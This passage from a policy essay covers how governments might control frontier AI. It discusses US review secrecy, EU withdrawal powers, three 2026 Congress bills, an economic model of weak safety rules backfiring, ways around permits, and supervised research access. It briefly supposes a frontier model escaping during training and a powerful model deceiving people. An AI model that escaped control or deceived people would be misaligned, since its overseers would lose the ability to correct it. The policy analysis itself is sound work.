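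The process that followed has been just as opaque. The administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing models in early August but didn't publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to see the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

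Secrecy can make a company cautious, but it also gives the company a reason to please officials instead of making its models safer. Anthropic itself thinks the government should have "the ability to block unsafe deployments", but under a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Public criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to detect but would also slow the government down, so a law would need an emergency power, ideally one that expired after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

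### Europe's power to close its market

European Union law applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to require a provider to restrict its model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it, as well as to impose fines. A company can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

A company barred from the European market would lose many customers, but it could still train its model in California, release it in the United States and be admired around the world for being first. Some companies have already chosen to do without European users for a while. In 2024, for example, Meta decided not to release a new model in Europe because it found the rules there too unpredictable.

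European law also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would do little about a dangerous experiment by curious researchers inside a laboratory. The Commission's power over the market still depends partly on money, because the penalty for ignoring a demand to withdraw a model is a fine with the same maximum as the other fines. A director willing to pay it could in theory keep selling, though European customers and cloud companies would probably not want to help.

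### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed replacing the government's improvised controls with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills as they stood on December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

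| Bill | Status on December 4, 2026 | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions against others |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat; not law | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
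| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat; not law | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The original FRONTIER Act had support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it as H.R. 9925 in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Obernolte hasn't formally backed the revised version. All three proposals have very little time, because bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

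The MONITOR Act would control what companies release, so it would affect income more than curiosity or the prestige of a first announcement. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test models before companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the government limit how fast developers add capabilities or inputs such as computing power, and require human oversight of AI research. These powers are the most likely to slow a developer who wants to be first.

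But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and in Gan's model the entire takeoff period lasts 18 months when laboratories race. The power to order an emergency halt is an exception and would take effect almost immediately.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Signing a statement is easy, and asking for tools isn't the same as agreeing to slow down. But the request suggests that a common limit would have supporters inside the companies, who could help inspectors understand what to look for.

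### When a weak rule is worse than none

A safety requirement can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. The developer chooses how much safety work to do, and the specialist then adds more. They share the revenue, which is higher if the product is safer.

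In a simple version, revenue equals the product's level of safety. The two companies split the revenue equally, and each spends the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 of safety, receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, so its profit is about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 that the companies reached without a rule. The developer knows that the specialist can't sell anything less safe, so it stops doing safety work. The specialist has to add all 0.49 itself. It stays in the market because it still makes a profit, though barely. The developer's profit rises, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

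| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 for the developer's model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

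In this example, a requirement for the finished product backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer earns more by doing its usual safety work. A requirement at or above the level the companies would have chosen anyway can't make the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that some weak requirement for the specialist backfires whenever the two companies share revenue and their costs follow this general pattern.

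In the model, a requirement that applies only to the developer doesn't backfire. Strong enough requirements for both companies can make both more profitable, as in the last row. Each company would want to do more safety work if it knew the other would too, and the law provides that assurance.

The model assumes that both companies want only profit. Suppose safety work also delayed the developer's release, and each unit of it reduced the developer's prestige by an amount the developer valued at 0.5. The developer would then do no safety work even without a rule, so requiring safety work from the specialist could not displace any of the developer's. A rule for the developer would matter more, because without one only the specialist would add any safety.

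The three bills in Congress avoid the main problem because they apply to the companies that build frontier models. But the theoretical model includes only one kind of safety, which the specialist can add as easily as the developer can. In practice, a specialist such as a hospital's software supplier can stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice but can't keep a frontier model from escaping during training.

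### Getting around a permit

A developer can try to avoid a permit requirement by working in secret, moving to another jurisdiction or persuading lawmakers to weaken the rules. Secrecy is of little use to someone who wants prestige, unless they plan to announce the result once it is too late to stop, as He Jiankui did. But secrecy can suit a researcher driven by curiosity, who can enjoy a forbidden experiment without telling anyone about it.

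Chips can reach another country even when their maker isn't allowed to sell them there. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips that a company called Megaspeed had allegedly diverted to China. Huang said he hadn't known about it, according to Hashim and colleagues. A trained model is even easier to move, especially once its weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) discusses this problem.

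Strict rules in one country could also help its rivals. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the American controls of June 2026 could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A director who wanted to be first would resent such rules more than a fine, because a foreign rival could get there first while the director waited for approval. An agreement between governments would reduce the problem, but each would have to trust that the other wasn't running a secret project.

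Companies can also influence rules before they take effect. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to block a dangerous model than under existing law. Regulators can't simply refuse to listen to companies, because they need the companies' knowledge.

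Regulators' ignorance is a more serious problem for permits than for liability, because a licensing body has to predict accidents, while a court can examine one that has already happened. Suppose a licensing body reviews 20 models, one of which would do $10 billion in damage. It has an 80 percent chance of catching that model but wrongly delays two of the 19 safe ones. The reviews prevent $8 billion in expected damage, so they are worthwhile only if each wrongful delay costs society less than $4 billion. If the dangerous model would instead do $1 trillion in damage, the reviews would be worthwhile even if each wrongful delay cost almost $400 billion.

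The regulator also has a personal reason to be too strict. People will blame it if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but patients may never find out if it delays a model that would have helped to cure their disease. When Anthropic turned off Fable, hundreds of millions of people lost access, and some were probably using it for the same kind of security work the government wanted to protect. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, the order did little to stop hackers.

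### Studying powerful models without racing to build them

Supervised access could give curious researchers much of what they want without letting them build or release anything dangerous. A company or public institute would keep a powerful model on its own secure computers. Researchers would apply to run a particular experiment, and staff would check the plan for danger, watch the work and review the results before releasing them. A researcher who wanted to see whether the model could create a computer worm would first have to explain how the worm would be contained.

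Astronomers already share expensive equipment in a similar way. A committee chooses who may use the James Webb Space Telescope, and the winners usually get a year of exclusive access to their data. They can analyze it carefully without worrying that someone else will publish first. An AI facility could offer the same protection to researchers whose experiments it approved.

Naudé and Dimitri's race model gives a rough upper limit on how much supervised access could help. If it replaced all the enjoyment the curious developer got from racing, that developer would invest 41 percent less, the same amount as one who wanted only profit. A developer who wanted profit and the prestige of being first would invest as much as before.

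The real effect on curious developers would probably be smaller. Many of them want to know whether a new training method works, which they can't learn by studying a finished model. They would need to train models under supervision, and this could create the capabilities the government was trying to delay. Approval would also take time, while a researcher at a company may be able to try an idea the same afternoon. The facility would need enough computing power and quick enough reviews to compete.

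Supervised access to someone else's model can still bring some prestige, since a researcher could become famous for discovering how a powerful model deceives people. But it can't satisfy a director who wants to be remembered for creating the first AGI.

If only a few people could study the most powerful model, researchers could also compete for the places, since being chosen would be an honor and those who got in first would have the best chance of making the important discoveries. A company that ran the facility could favor researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it. An independent committee could choose the experiments instead, and let several teams study the same question and publish on the same day.
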